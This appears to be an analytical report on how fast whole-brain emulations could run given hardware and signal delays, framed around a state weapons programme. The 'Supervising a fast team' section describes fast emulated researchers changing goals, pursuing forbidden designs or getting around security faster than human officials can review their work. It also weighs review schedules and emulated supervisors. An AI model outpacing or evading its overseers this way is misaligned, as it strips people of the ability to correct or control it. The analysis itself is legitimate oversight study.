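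In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), an interview for a research initiative at MIT, Hanson said that emulations run at a wide range of speeds and that a thousand times human speed is typical. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's description of his book turns that typical speed into a maximum, saying that emulations live at speeds "up to a thousand times faster than humans". A planner who took the thousand for a hardware limit would see no point in building a faster machine, while one who assumed that any emulation could reach it would badly underestimate the hardware needed. At 9,000 H100s' worth of processing for each multiple of human speed, one emulation at s = 1,000 would need nine million, more than a fifth of the world's stock.

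Forecasts for the earliest emulations are much lower. *Variations* has them start near human speed and move early to the faster common speed. Sandberg and Bostrom also thought that early emulations would probably run close to real time, or more slowly if computing power was the bottleneck. Most of the brain simulations they reviewed ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than biology. The slowest, with about as many neurons as a human brain, needed 50 days on 27 processors to simulate one second. They thought the simulations were slow mainly because laboratories tend to choose the largest model their computers can finish in an acceptable time. A state might similarly start its first emulation as soon as it had enough hardware to run one at all.

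The table sets the estimates beside the hardware each one requires. The 2,000 comes from putting a present-day clock speed into Hanson's switching argument.

| Estimate | Speed factor (s) | Premises | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scales*, signal speed | 1 million to 300 million | Nerve signals travel at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, circuit signals at half the speed of light | A machine the size of a brain |
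| *Scales*, switching speed | At least 1 million | A neuron reacts in 20 milliseconds; simulating one firing takes 10,000 switching cycles | The fastest known circuits, with cheap energy and cooling |
| Switching speed with a present-day clock | 2,000 | The same, at a billion cycles a second | Current graphics chips, with no delay for memory or communication |
| Henson | 1 million, perhaps 100 million | The brain has the equivalent of a 200-hertz clock; one computer cycle does the work of one brain cycle | A water-cooled ten-centimetre cube using 20 kilowatts |
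| *Variations*, typical speed | 250 to 4,000 | Emulations work in large cities, have careers of about a century and double their economy every month | Mature emulation hardware, run below its highest economical speed |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, early emulations | About 1, or less | Owners run the first emulations as soon as computers are powerful enough | Large parallel computers |
| djbinder | About 5 | Delay between chips sets the limit | H100-class chips with present connections |

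## How signal delay limits the speed of one emulated brain

Adding processors to one emulation eventually stops making it much faster, because signals take time to travel between them. Beyond that point, extra hardware is more useful for running another copy. That point depends on how quickly the machine can complete a single time step.

### One simulation cycle

Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of simulating neurons into four phases, which the computer repeats until the simulation ends.

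In the update phase, each processor calculates the new voltages of its own neurons and records which ones fired. In the collocate phase, it packs their ID numbers into a message. In the communicate phase, the processors exchange their messages. In the deliver phase, each processor looks up the synapses that connect the fired neurons to its own neurons and adds the strength of each synapse to the receiving neuron's input. A real spike takes time to travel along a nerve fibre, so the processor stores each input in a slot for the future step when it should take effect.

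A processor can't go on to the next cycle until it has every spike that might affect its neurons. If it started early, a neuron might fail to fire because a spike it needed was still crossing the network. The shortest nerve delay in the model therefore determines how long the processors can work between exchanges. In the circuit that Schöfmann and colleagues simulated, the shortest delay is 0.1 milliseconds, the same as the time step, so the processors have to exchange spikes at every step. The steps are short because neurons in the cortex time their spikes precisely, to within a fraction of a millisecond according to *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025).

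Each cycle also lasts until its slowest processor finishes. The simulation by Schöfmann and colleagues divides spike delivery among 35,328 threads, sequences of instructions that run side by side. They estimate that a thread has 2.7 synapses to process in an average step, but that the busiest thread has about 18, and the others have to wait for it. Dividing the same spikes among more threads lowers the average faster than it lowers the maximum, so a larger machine spends more of its time waiting.

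### The time available for each step

A step of 0.1 milliseconds is 100 microseconds of the emulated person's life. At human speed, the machine has 100 microseconds of wall-clock time to complete the cycle. At speed factor s, it has

time per cycle = 100 ÷ s microseconds

The table compares this with the travel time of light and with the time a message takes to make a single hop between computers on a modern supercomputer. Feng and colleagues measured a hop at 1.07 microseconds on LineShine, the Chinese machine they used for CerebroSim. LineShine topped the world supercomputer ranking in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026).

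| Speed factor (s) | Time per cycle | Network hops that fit into one cycle | Distance light covers in one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 93 | 30 kilometres |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 19 | 6 kilometres |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | 9 | 3 kilometres |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | 0.9 | 300 metres |
| 1,000 | 0.1 microseconds | 0.09 | 30 metres |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 microseconds | 0.00009 | 3 centimetres |

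At a hundred times human speed, one network hop takes longer than the whole cycle, so the emulation couldn't keep up even if the processors had nothing to calculate. At a thousand times, the network would have to be more than ten times faster than LineShine's just to deliver the spikes on time.

Most of the delay in each hop comes from electronics, which engineers can make faster, but the speed of light sets a minimum delay. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so it takes half a microsecond to cross a hall 100 metres wide. If every processor has to receive spikes from every other at each step, an emulation in that hall can't run faster than about 200 times human speed. To run at a thousand times human speed, the machine would have to fit within 20 metres, and at a million times, within two centimetres.

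Sandberg and Bostrom calculated distances ten times longer than those in the table, because they allowed each signal one millisecond of biological time rather than the 0.1 milliseconds of one step. Their distances would apply to a machine laid out like a brain, with neighbouring regions simulated on neighbouring processors and distant regions on distant processors. A machine that assigns neurons to processors at random has to stay within the table's shorter distances.

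### The estimate of five times human speed

The 2026 calculation behind the fivefold estimate starts from the 20,000 H100s that one emulation needs for its memory. Each chip simulates 4.3 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons. A neuron takes about 345 arithmetic operations per step, so each chip does about 1.5 billion operations per step. At 130 trillion operations a second, the chip's rate with 16-bit numbers, this takes 11 microseconds.

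At five times human speed the cycle lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves nine for exchanging spikes and delivering them to synapses. At ten times human speed it lasts ten microseconds, less than the 11 that the neurons alone need. The fivefold figure therefore depends on a judgement that nine microseconds is enough to exchange and deliver the spikes. Nobody has measured how long those steps take on 20,000 chips.

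The effect of adding more chips follows from a simple formula:

s = 100 ÷ (w ÷ G + b)

Here w is the number of microseconds a single chip would need to do all the computing in one step. G is the number of chips, and b is the communication time per step in microseconds, which adding chips does not reduce. For the fleet above, w is 11 × 20,000 = 220,000. If b is 9, then s = 100 ÷ (11 + 9) = 5.

As G grows, w ÷ G shrinks towards zero and s approaches 100 ÷ b. This is the machine's speed ceiling, the limit on one emulation's speed factor however much hardware it gets. With b = 9, the ceiling is about 11.

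Suppose the owner has 200,000 chips. The table below illustrates the choice, using values of w and b from the fivefold estimate rather than from any real machine.

| Copies (N) | Chips per emulation (G) | Computing time per step | Speed factor (s) | Thinking budget (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 11 microseconds | 5.0 | 50 |
| 5 | 40,000 | 5.5 microseconds | 6.9 | 34 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 2.2 microseconds | 8.9 | 18 |
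| 1 | 200,000 | 1.1 microseconds | 9.9 | 9.9 |

Ten times as many chips make one emulation only about twice as fast, from five times human speed to about ten, because the chips spend more of their time waiting for messages. The same chips, split into ten separate fleets, would run ten emulations at five times human speed, which together would produce about five times as much thought as the single faster one.

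The fivefold figure is probably too high for 20,000 chips, because the 11 microseconds cover only the neurons' own equations. The same source's broader processing estimate, once corrected, would require 9,000 chips at human speed, which raises w from 220,000 to 900,000. Computing alone would then take 45 microseconds per step on 20,000 chips, and with b = 9 the emulation would run at 1.9 times human speed. Reaching five times human speed would take about 82,000 chips.

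The larger w makes concentrating the hardware more attractive, because there is more computing to divide among the chips. On 200,000 chips, the owner could run ten emulations at 1.9 times human speed or one at 7.4 times. The single emulation would be four times as fast but would produce 60 per cent less thought than the ten combined. The maximum speed is still about 11 times human speed, because it depends only on b.

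Signal delay also changes the earlier example of a state with 100,000 chips. Two emulations fitted at s = 5 only because the example left out communication time. If b is 9, they would run at s = 3.7.

### What simulations have achieved

*A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations* (Albers, Pronold and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to test how well a simulation uses additional hardware. In a weak-scaling test, the network grows in proportion to the hardware, and scaling is perfect if the running time stays the same. In a strong-scaling test, the network stays the same size as hardware is added, and scaling is perfect if doubling the hardware halves the running time.

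Good weak scaling means that a big enough machine can hold a whole brain. Only strong scaling shows how fast one brain can run, so it is the relevant test for choosing between speed and copies. Albers and colleagues also recommend strong scaling for finding the shortest running time of a network of natural size.

The most thorough strong-scaling evidence comes from a model that engineers have competed to simulate, a circuit of one square millimetre of cortex with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Schöfmann and colleagues ran it on AI chips from the British company Graphcore. It reached a record 22.7 times real time on four chips, but no more than 15.6 times on eight.

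By the formula, four chips took 4.4 microseconds per step and eight took 6.4. Doubling the number of chips halved the work on each one but added more communication time than it saved in computation. This circuit ran fastest on the fewest chips that could hold it in memory.

The circuit's neurons are very simple, with a single voltage each, and updating them took less time than any other phase. Delivering the spikes took the longest. A full emulation would have more calculation to divide among its chips, so extra hardware should keep speeding it up beyond the point where this circuit stopped gaining. Still, a step took 4.4 microseconds, or about 8,000 ticks of the chip's clock, on some of the fastest hardware available with almost nothing to calculate. Simulating the 20 milliseconds in which a neuron reacts takes about 1.6 million ticks, whereas Hanson's example of a millionfold speedup allows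 10,000.

Speeds for this circuit rose about fortyfold between 2018 and 2026, with most of the gain coming by 2023. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, reached 1.9 times real time on two ordinary computers. A system of 35 boards with reprogrammable chips reached 20 times real time in 2023, and the record has risen by little more than a tenth since. Schöfmann and colleagues write that modellers hope to reach 100 times real time, which would leave one microsecond per step, about as long as a single network hop takes.

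Larger models run far more slowly. GeekWire reported in 2025 that a detailed model of the mouse cortex took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, a 2026 review, reports that simulating ten seconds of activity in a model of one human hemisphere, with millions of neurons, takes about 200 core-hours on a 768-core machine. This works out to about 94 times slower than real time.

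The fastest human-scale run with a known speed is still the one on 14,012 graphics processors. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) reports that it ran 65 times slower than real time when neurons fired an average of 7 times per second, 79 times slower at 15 and 119 times slower at 30. The often-quoted 1/120 of real time therefore applies only to the highest rate. Real cortical neurons fire less often than any of these rates, so 1/65 is the fairer figure.

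Even this overstates the simulation's performance, because the simulation used a time step of one millisecond instead of 0.1. It also left out nerve delays and learning, and had 47.8 trillion synapses, less than a third as many as a human brain. At the lowest firing rate, each step took 65 milliseconds. An emulation running at five times human speed with 0.1-millisecond steps would have to complete each step in 20 microseconds, over 3,000 times faster, with more complicated neurons.

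Better chips would close part of that gap. The processors in the run each had a third of an H100's memory bandwidth and held about six million neurons on average, compared with 4.3 million in the fivefold estimate. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Digital Twin Brain*, a companion report on the same run, that memory access and communication limited its speed more than calculation did. Event-driven methods and better networks would have to provide most of the remaining improvement.

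CerebroSim is newer and has 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many, and it ran on 18,432 of LineShine's computers. Feng and colleagues report that the main part of the simulation took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds of computing, but not how much biological time it covered, so readers can't calculate its speed factor from the paper. The simulation averaged 24 quadrillion operations a second, about 1 per cent of the rate that Xinhua reports for LineShine on the ranking's benchmark.

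CerebroSim's main simulation kept a weak-scaling efficiency of 91 per cent as the researchers enlarged the model along with the machine, which grew from 144 computers to 18,432. In the strong-scaling test of the whole brain, four times as many computers ran it 3.8 times as fast, an efficiency of 94 per cent. These figures do not establish that the owner of an emulation could keep gaining speed almost in proportion to hardware.

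In a test with half a brain, going from 2,304 computers to 9,216 made the simulation 3.7 times as fast, but doubling the number to 18,432 made it only 1.5 times as fast. Feng and colleagues explain that the calculation no longer took long enough to overlap with all the communication. A whole brain would need about 37,000 computers to have as few neurons per computer as in the 18,432-computer run, and LineShine has 22,680. The whole-brain test may therefore have scaled so well because the machine was too small to reach that limit.

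The half-brain results also suggest that the formula overestimates the efficiency of large fleets. Fitted to the first two machine sizes, it predicts an efficiency of 85 per cent on 18,432 computers, but the measured figure was 71 per cent. Communication time evidently grew with the size of the machine, as it did on the Graphcore chips. If b grows in this way, an emulation runs fastest at a certain fleet size, and adding more chips slows it down.

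| Simulation | Neurons | Hardware | Speed factor (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical circuit, 2018 | 77,000 | One graphics processor | About 0.5 |
| Cortical circuit, 2021 | 77,000 | Two ordinary computers | 1.9 |
| Cortical circuit, 2023 | 77,000 | One graphics processor | 3.7 |
| Cortical circuit, 2023 | 77,000 | 35 boards with reprogrammable circuits | 20 |
| Cortical circuit, 2026 | 77,000 | Four Graphcore chips | 22.7 |
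| Cortical circuit, 2026 | 77,000 | Eight Graphcore chips | At most 15.6 |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | Fugaku | 1/32 |
| Large network on Japan's K computer | 6 billion | 63,504 computers | 1/322 |
| Human-scale network | 86 billion | 14,012 graphics processors | 1/65 to 1/119 |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 18,432 computers | Not reported |

### How far the ceiling could rise

The most promising of several ways to reduce communication time or make better use of it relies on the brain's own signal delays. A spike that takes several milliseconds to reach its target in a real brain does not have to cross the network within one step of the simulation. In CerebroSim, the average delay is 75.7 steps and the longest is 354. In each step, the software first sends the spikes that other computers need immediately, then uses any spare capacity to send those they will need later. Feng and colleagues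 found that this made the whole simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times faster than with the standard way of exchanging messages.

The shortest delay is still one step, so some spikes must arrive before the next step begins. If engineers could arrange the neurons so that every connection between chips had a delay of at least ten steps, the chips would need to exchange spikes only once every ten steps. The communication time per step would then fall from b to b ÷ 10. With b = 9 and w = 220,000, the emulation's speed would rise from 5 to 8.4 on 20,000 chips, and from 9.9 to 50 on 200,000. The ceiling would rise from 11 to 111.

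This works only if b is mostly the delay in starting and handling each message, rather than the time to transmit its contents. CerebroSim's figures suggest that it often is. The average message contains 357 bytes, while network links work most efficiently with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Ten steps' worth of spikes would nearly fill a 4,000-byte packet.

Arranging the neurons across chips is harder. Chips that simulate opposite sides of the brain could go about a millisecond, or ten steps, between exchanges, because even a fast fibre takes that long to cross it. Chips that simulate neighbouring patches of cortex would have to exchange signals more often, because the cortex is a continuous sheet and neurons on either side of any boundary have connections with very short delays. If all neurons were as densely packed as in the standard circuit, each of 20,000 chips would hold a patch of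 cortex about 7.5 millimetres across. With 200,000 chips, each patch would shrink to about 2.4 millimetres, and more of the short connections would run between chips, which would reduce the slack in communication time that makes the extra speed possible.

Direct links between neighbouring chips could carry the urgent spikes, while the wider network carried the rest. In a related step, Lu and colleagues put strongly connected neurons on the same processor, which cut the heaviest traffic between processors by about half. The full tenfold reduction in communication time is best treated as an upper limit. A twofold to fourfold gain, as in CerebroSim, is closer to what engineers have demonstrated.

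A longer time step would help even more if the emulation remained accurate enough. Lengthening the step from 0.1 milliseconds to one millisecond cuts the number of steps by a factor of ten, so an emulation limited to five times human speed could run at 50 times. Lu and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy by comparing steps of 1 millisecond with steps of 0.001 milliseconds. After one second of simulated activity, the neurons' voltages differed by about 5 per cent, and the errors tended to grow over longer periods.

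These errors may not rule out the longer step. Albers and colleagues note that networks of neurons are often chaotic, so tiny differences grow quickly, and even two accurate simulators agree only on statistics such as average firing rates. An emulated person might think just as well with slightly different voltages. But if their thinking depends on the precise timing of spikes, a one-millisecond step would damage it. No one yet has a working emulation to test this on.

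Faster memory shortens the rest of the cycle. Graphcore's chips hold all their data in small memories beside each core. A core can read its memory in six clock cycles, compared with about 30 for the nearest memory on an A100, which is a large part of why Graphcore's chips hold the speed record. But each chip has only about 0.9 gigabytes of this memory. At four chips for every 300 million synapses, a human brain would need about 2.3 million chips. The simulation stores only seven bytes per synapse. One that could learn would need three or four times as much, bringing the total nearer to 7 or 8 million chips.

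If each step on such a machine took no longer than it does on four chips, the emulation would run about 23 times faster than a person. Since eight chips already did worse than four, keeping steps that short would be very difficult without also using the nerve delays. On-chip memory alone probably can't let a whole-brain emulation run at much more than 20 times human speed, and present chips would not get near that.

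Some hardware imitates neurons more directly. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes a model of a fruit fly's brain on Intel's Loihi 2, a chip with circuits designed for spiking neurons. The model ran faster than real time, but only when few neurons were firing. Such chips spend little time on silent neurons, which suits a brain because few of its neurons fire at once, but a burst of activity would slow the emulation down.

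Analogue hardware could in principle run much faster. In BrainScaleS-2, a German system, the voltage in a physical circuit follows the same kind of curve as the voltage in a neuron, only about a thousand times faster. The circuit does not calculate in steps, so there is no cycle to complete. But each chip has only 131,072 synapses, and Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the standard cortical circuit would need over 2,000 chips. A whole brain would need about 1.3 billion chips. Each neuron circuit also has only 256 synapses, while neurons in the cortical model have 3,880.

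Spikes would still have to travel between those chips. A spike on a fast fibre crosses the brain in about a millisecond. At a thousand times human speed, it would have to do so in one microsecond of wall-clock time, slightly less than a single hop takes on LineShine. Even these spikes would arrive late on today's best networks, and spikes between neighbouring neurons would have a tenth of that time or less. To run a whole brain at this speed, engineers would need to pack far more synapses onto each chip and connect the chips through a much faster network.

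## How delay separates fast emulations from colleagues, supervisors and instruments

Two emulated people in conversation can tolerate much longer signal delays than the parts of a single emulated brain can. A spike may have only 0.1 milliseconds of biological time to reach its target, but a listener barely notices if a reply arrives a tenth of a second late. Running an emulation faster shortens both limits in wall-clock time. In a paper on the physical limits of very large computers, Sandberg states the general rule that the faster a system processes information, the longer its communication delays seem from the inside.

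### How far apart fast colleagues can be

Hanson's figure of 15 kilometres for emulations at a thousand times human speed follows from human reaction time. People take at least a tenth of a second to react, so a shorter delay doesn't disturb a conversation in virtual reality. At s = 1,000, a subjective tenth of a second lasts 0.1 milliseconds of wall-clock time. Light covers 30 kilometres in that time, enough to travel 15 kilometres and back. For any speed factor,

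greatest distance = 300,000 km per second × 0.1 seconds ÷ (2 × s) = 15,000 km ÷ s

This formula also reproduces the distances that Hanson's conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012) gave for other speeds: about 1,000 kilometres at 16 times human speed, 60 kilometres at 256 times and one metre at 16 million times.

Through optical fibre, at about 70 per cent of that speed, all the distances are 30 per cent shorter.

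| Speed factor (s) | Wall-clock time for a subjective tenth of a second | Greatest distance at full light speed | Greatest distance through fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 milliseconds | 15,000 km | 10,500 km |
| 5 | 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,100 km |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 150 km | 105 km |
| 1,000 | 0.1 milliseconds | 15 km | 10.5 km |

A signal in fibre would need about 190 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth and return. Real networks are slower because cables take detours and equipment adds delay. An essay from about 2011 on the speed of thought, *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, puts the usual delay on links around the world at 200 to 300 milliseconds.

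People can still hold a conversation with a delay they notice. Henson's article *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* puts the limit for anything like a telephone call at a round trip of two subjective seconds. That makes every distance at full light speed 20 times longer, so emulations at s = 1,000 could talk from 300 kilometres apart, though they would often interrupt each other.

Copies at human speed can therefore work together from almost anywhere. A state could put each one in any data centre with 20,000 suitable chips and 14 megawatts to spare. It could still spread copies across a large country if they ran at five times human speed, but a team at a thousand times human speed would have to fit within one city. Each member of that team would need nine million H100s, which would draw up to 6.3 gigawatts, about the output of six large nuclear reactors. Human-speed copies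 doing the same amount of thinking would need at least as much power, but the state could draw it from many places. A rival also couldn't halt the whole project by cutting the power to one site, although the state would have more sites to guard.

Financial firms already pay to be close to one another's computers. Henson cites high-frequency traders who moved into hollowed-out buildings in Lower Manhattan to save a few microseconds. He suggests that emulations could transfer to hardware closer to a colleague, and that a community might keep a tenth of its hardware empty for this. In a state with memory for only five emulations, keeping one place empty would reduce the staff by a fifth.

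### How long ordinary waits last

Human colleagues cause much longer delays than cables do. The table converts some ordinary waits into subjective time. The 60-millisecond network round trip is roughly the time a signal takes to cross 6,300 kilometres of fibre and return.

| Wait | Wall-clock time | At s = 5 | At s = 100 | At s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network round trip | 60 milliseconds | 0.3 seconds | 6 seconds | 1 minute |
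| A person's reply | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 17 hours |
| A human meeting | 1 hour | 5 hours | 4 days | 6 weeks |
| A working day | 8 hours | 40 hours | 33 days | 11 months |
| An office closed overnight | 16 hours | 3 days | 2 months | 1.8 years |
| An office closed for the weekend | 64 hours | 13 days | 9 months | 7.3 years |

At five times human speed, these delays hardly matter. In its own time, an emulation waits five minutes for a quick answer and a few days for one that comes the next morning, much as people do when they write to a busy colleague. Since djbinder estimates that present chips would limit an emulation to about that speed, the first emulations could probably work with humans without much trouble.

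At much higher speeds, an emulation could hardly interact with a person in the same room. In the passage Milan reproduces, Bostrom says the teacup would take several hours to fall for an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed. This is too long for an ordinary drop, since a cup falls one metre in 0.45 seconds, which would be 75 subjective minutes at that speed. At s = 1,000, the fall would take seven and a half subjective minutes, and the friend's apology for dropping the cup would take most of a subjective hour.

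In any conversation, the slowest party sets the pace. Suppose a task requires k exchanges with a human expert who takes h minutes to answer each question, and the emulation thinks for t subjective minutes before asking the next. The task then takes

wall-clock time = k × (h + t ÷ s)

With ten exchanges, one-minute answers and an hour of thought before each question, the task takes 610 minutes at human speed. At s = 5 it takes 130 minutes, which is 4.7 times faster, so the owner gets nearly all the benefit of the extra speed. At s = 100 it takes 16 minutes. At s = 1,000 it takes 10.6 minutes, which is only 58 times faster, and no speedup could reduce it below the ten minutes spent waiting for answers.

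Conversations between emulations at different speeds have the same problem, but the slower one can speed up. In his 2012 talk, Hanson describes a firm of 341 people in which each boss manages four people. He replaces the top 21 managers with one who runs 21 times faster and spends less time in meetings, because 21 managers no longer have to coordinate with each other. The line managers temporarily run at the boss's speed when they meet, so an hour's discussion takes under three minutes of real time. On a fixed stock of hardware, each line manager would need the processing power of 20 more human-speed emulations during the meeting, or 180,000 H100s.

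A smaller firm could do about as much work if everyone in it ran at 16 times human speed. It would have 16 workers, four line managers and one boss, and would need almost exactly the same processing power, but memory for only 21 emulations instead of 321. Current chips probably couldn't run an emulation at 16 or 21 times human speed, but the comparison suggests that an owner short of memory should slow emulations down only when their work requires it, such as when they deal with humans or slow equipment.

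### Computers and instruments

Computers also seem slower to a fast emulation. *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* points out that faster hardware of the same kind doesn't shorten the subjective wait, because the mind speeds up along with the computer. An hour-long weapons calculation takes six subjective weeks at s = 1,000. If the calculation divides well, the team could split it among more processors, but with a fixed amount of hardware those processors would have to come from the emulations.

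The essay also suggests copying most of the internet onto local machines, because at a million times human speed, fetching data from distant sites would take a subjective day or two. A team at s = 1,000 would have a milder version of the problem. A gigabyte-per-second link would deliver only a megabyte per subjective second, and each request to a distant library would take about a subjective minute. A project could avoid most of these delays by loading its library beforehand.

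Physical equipment is harder to adapt. Hanson explains that human reaction time suits the size of the human body, whose parts don't move back and forth more than about ten times a second. An emulation 16 times faster would feel comfortable in a body 16 times shorter. Hanson estimates that an emulation at a thousand times human speed would suit a body about a millimetre tall. If it used a full-sized robot arm that took two seconds to lift a flask, it would experience the wait as 33 minutes. Human-speed copies would be much better suited to handling laboratory equipment.

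Fast emulations would be useful for controlling processes too quick for people. If a fault develops over ten milliseconds during a test, an emulation running at s = 1,000 has ten subjective seconds to respond, long enough to notice the fault and shut down the machine if the emulation's hardware is nearby. The test would still take as long as it would with a human operator.

### Pausing during waits

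An emulation doesn't have to live through these waits. Its owner can pause it when it asks a question and resume it when the answer arrives, so the reply seems immediate to the emulation. A commenter on *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* similarly suggests that a mind bored by watching a bullet cross a room could go to sleep for a few milliseconds.

Pausing an emulation while it waits spares it boredom and frees its processors for other emulations, but the project still loses the wall-clock time. The paused emulation also takes up as much memory as it did while running.

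Suppose two emulations share 40,000 H100-class chips, with each brain spread over all of them. Both can run at 1.9 times human speed, according to the formula for signal delay with the corrected processing estimate and nine microseconds of communication per step. If one pauses, the other can use all the processors and run at 3.2 times human speed. A third emulation still can't fit, because the two brains fill the memory. During a long wait, such as a weekend, the owner could save the paused emulation to disk and load another.

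At s = 1,000, frequent questions to humans would leave a single emulation paused most of the time. If it thinks for a subjective hour and then waits a minute for an answer, it runs for 3.6 seconds out of every 63.6. Keeping the processors busy would take about 18 emulations working in turn. Their memory would fit on 360,000 chips, a small part of the nine million needed for processing, so the owner could easily keep them all loaded. But each would average only 57 times human speed, and answering their questions would take nearly as many human experts as there are emulations.

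### Supervising a fast team

Officials would have to supervise the emulations as well as answer their questions. Sandberg warns in his 2018 review that speeding up a process can lead to loss of control, because people can't track rapid changes or parts of the system get out of step. In a weapons programme, an emulated research team could change its goals, take up a forbidden design or find a way around its security before anyone in government has read its last report.

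If every emulation writes one page per subjective day, one at s = 1,000 and a thousand at s = 1 both produce a thousand pages a day for someone to read. An official who takes two minutes over each page can read 240 in an eight-hour day. If the official finds a mistake a day after it was made, each human-speed copy has done only one more day's work, but the fast emulation has done 2.7 years' work and may have based most of it on the mistake.

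The state could make the fast emulation pause for approval at regular intervals. If it works for a subjective time T between reviews and each review takes a wall-clock time r, its average speed is

average speed = T ÷ (T ÷ s + r)

The table gives the result when a review takes one hour and an official is always on duty.

| Subjective time between reviews | Average speed at s = 5 | Average speed at s = 100 | Average speed at s = 1,000 |
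|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4.1 | 19 | 23 |
| 1 week | 4.9 | 63 | 144 |
| 30 days | 5.0 | 88 | 419 |

If an emulation had to wait for an hour-long review after each subjective day of work, it would lose less than a fifth of its progress at five times human speed, but almost 98 per cent at a thousand times. Hiring more officials would help much more with a thousand human-speed copies than with one fast emulation. The copies would need a thousand hours of review a day, which 125 officials could provide by each working eight hours. With the fast emulation, officials could divide up the review of one day's work, but they couldn't review the next day's work until they had approved the first and the emulation had done the second.

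A government in a race would be tempted to review less often. Sandberg notes that competitive pressure can make speedups less safe, and that fast decisions may be worse because they rest on little data. Lack of data is an especially strong concern for a team that experiences months between test results, because it could make hundreds of design decisions without learning anything new about how the weapon behaves.

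Another option is to emulate a trusted official and run the copy at the team's speed. A supervisor who watched one researcher constantly would use as much processing power as the researcher, while one who checked a tenth of the work and paused the rest of the time would use about a tenth as much. The supervisor could stop dangerous research within minutes of subjective time. But the human government would have to trust a supervisor who lived through 2.7 years between daily briefings, mostly in the company of the researchers.

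Human officials would also be at a disadvantage in any argument with the team. If an official pauses for ten seconds to think, an emulation at s = 1,000 has nearly three hours to prepare its next reply. Hanson expects faster emulations to win arguments and become bosses, but here they would be subordinates. Officials could avoid the disadvantage by pausing the researcher and questioning a copy at human speed. They could also consult earlier saved copies, which Hanson thinks courts could use to establish what an emulation knew and intended. A copy saved before a disputed decision would have had no time to prepare a defence of it.

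## How research divides among copies

Even if a team of emulations never had to consult a human, its members would still have to wait for each other's results. For example, an engineer can't choose the thickness of a casing until a colleague has calculated the pressure inside it. The more of this waiting a project involves, the more its owner gains by running a few emulations fast instead of many at human speed.

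### The critical path and Amdahl's law

Suppose a weapon design needs two person-years of thought to work out the pressure, then three to design a casing that can withstand it. Writing the guidance software takes another four and depends on neither. If only one copy can work on each job, two copies at human speed finish all nine person-years of work in five years. More copies would not finish any sooner. Working out the pressure and then designing the casing is the project's critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before.

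The serial share, q, is the fraction of a project's thinking that has to happen in sequence. In this example it is five-ninths. Amdahl's law, which dates from a 1967 paper on computer design, shows how q limits the gain from adding workers. If the rest of the work divides perfectly, N copies finish sooner than one by a factor of

1 ÷ (q + (1 − q) ÷ N)

If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, a thousand copies finish only 9.9 times as fast as one, and no number of copies can finish more than ten times as fast. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) describes this limit as a hard upper bound on what parallel processing can achieve.

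Speed shortens both parts of the work. For a project that needs W person-years of thinking,

elapsed time = W × [q ÷ s + (1 − q) ÷ (N × s)]

The first term is the time one emulation takes to do the serial work, and the second is the time all the copies take to do the rest together. Because N × s equals the thinking budget C, how the owner divides the hardware affects only the first term. The second is the same in every row of the table below, which assumes W = 1,000 and C = 1,000.

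| Copies (N) | Speed factor (s) | Elapsed time if q = 0.1 | Elapsed time if q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 101 years | 2.0 years |
| 200 | 5 | 21 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 year | 1 year |

If running one emulation N times faster takes no more hardware than running N copies, the fast emulation finishes at least as early as the copies, because it can do in turn whatever they do at once. When only a thousandth of the work is serial, though, the copies take just a year longer, and speeding them up to only five times human speed removes most of the difference.

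The formula also assumes that the serial work and the shared work take turns. If they can overlap, the elapsed time can fall as low as W × q ÷ s or W ÷ C, whichever is larger. The two are equal when

s = q × C

and running emulations faster than this gains nothing. With a tenth of the work serial and C = 1,000, the most useful speed is therefore a hundred times human speed. With C = 10, which is closer to what a state could afford at first, it is human speed itself. One copy could spend a year on the critical path while nine others did the remaining nine person-years. A small team has less to lose from running slowly because it doesn't have enough members to finish the shared work early.

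### Choosing each step after seeing the last

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but a researcher who sees each result before choosing the next task may need to do less. Suppose a team is looking for the right value of a design setting among 1,000 possibilities. Each calculation takes one person-year and shows whether the value tried is right, too high or too low. The team can't use the right value until it has completed the calculation for that value.

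A single emulation can try the middle value first and rule out half the possibilities with each calculation. Ten copies can try ten evenly spaced values in each round and rule out about ten-elevenths. A thousand copies simply try everything. With C = 1,000, the worst cases are:

| Copies (N) | Speed factor (s) | Rounds | Calculations | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 year |
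| 100 | 10 | 2 | 109 | 73 days |
| 10 | 100 | 3 | 28 | 11 days |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 3.7 days |

The single emulation does a hundredth as much work as the thousand copies. Most of the time saved comes from the first increases in speed, because even with only two rounds, the team can use what it learned in the first round during the second.

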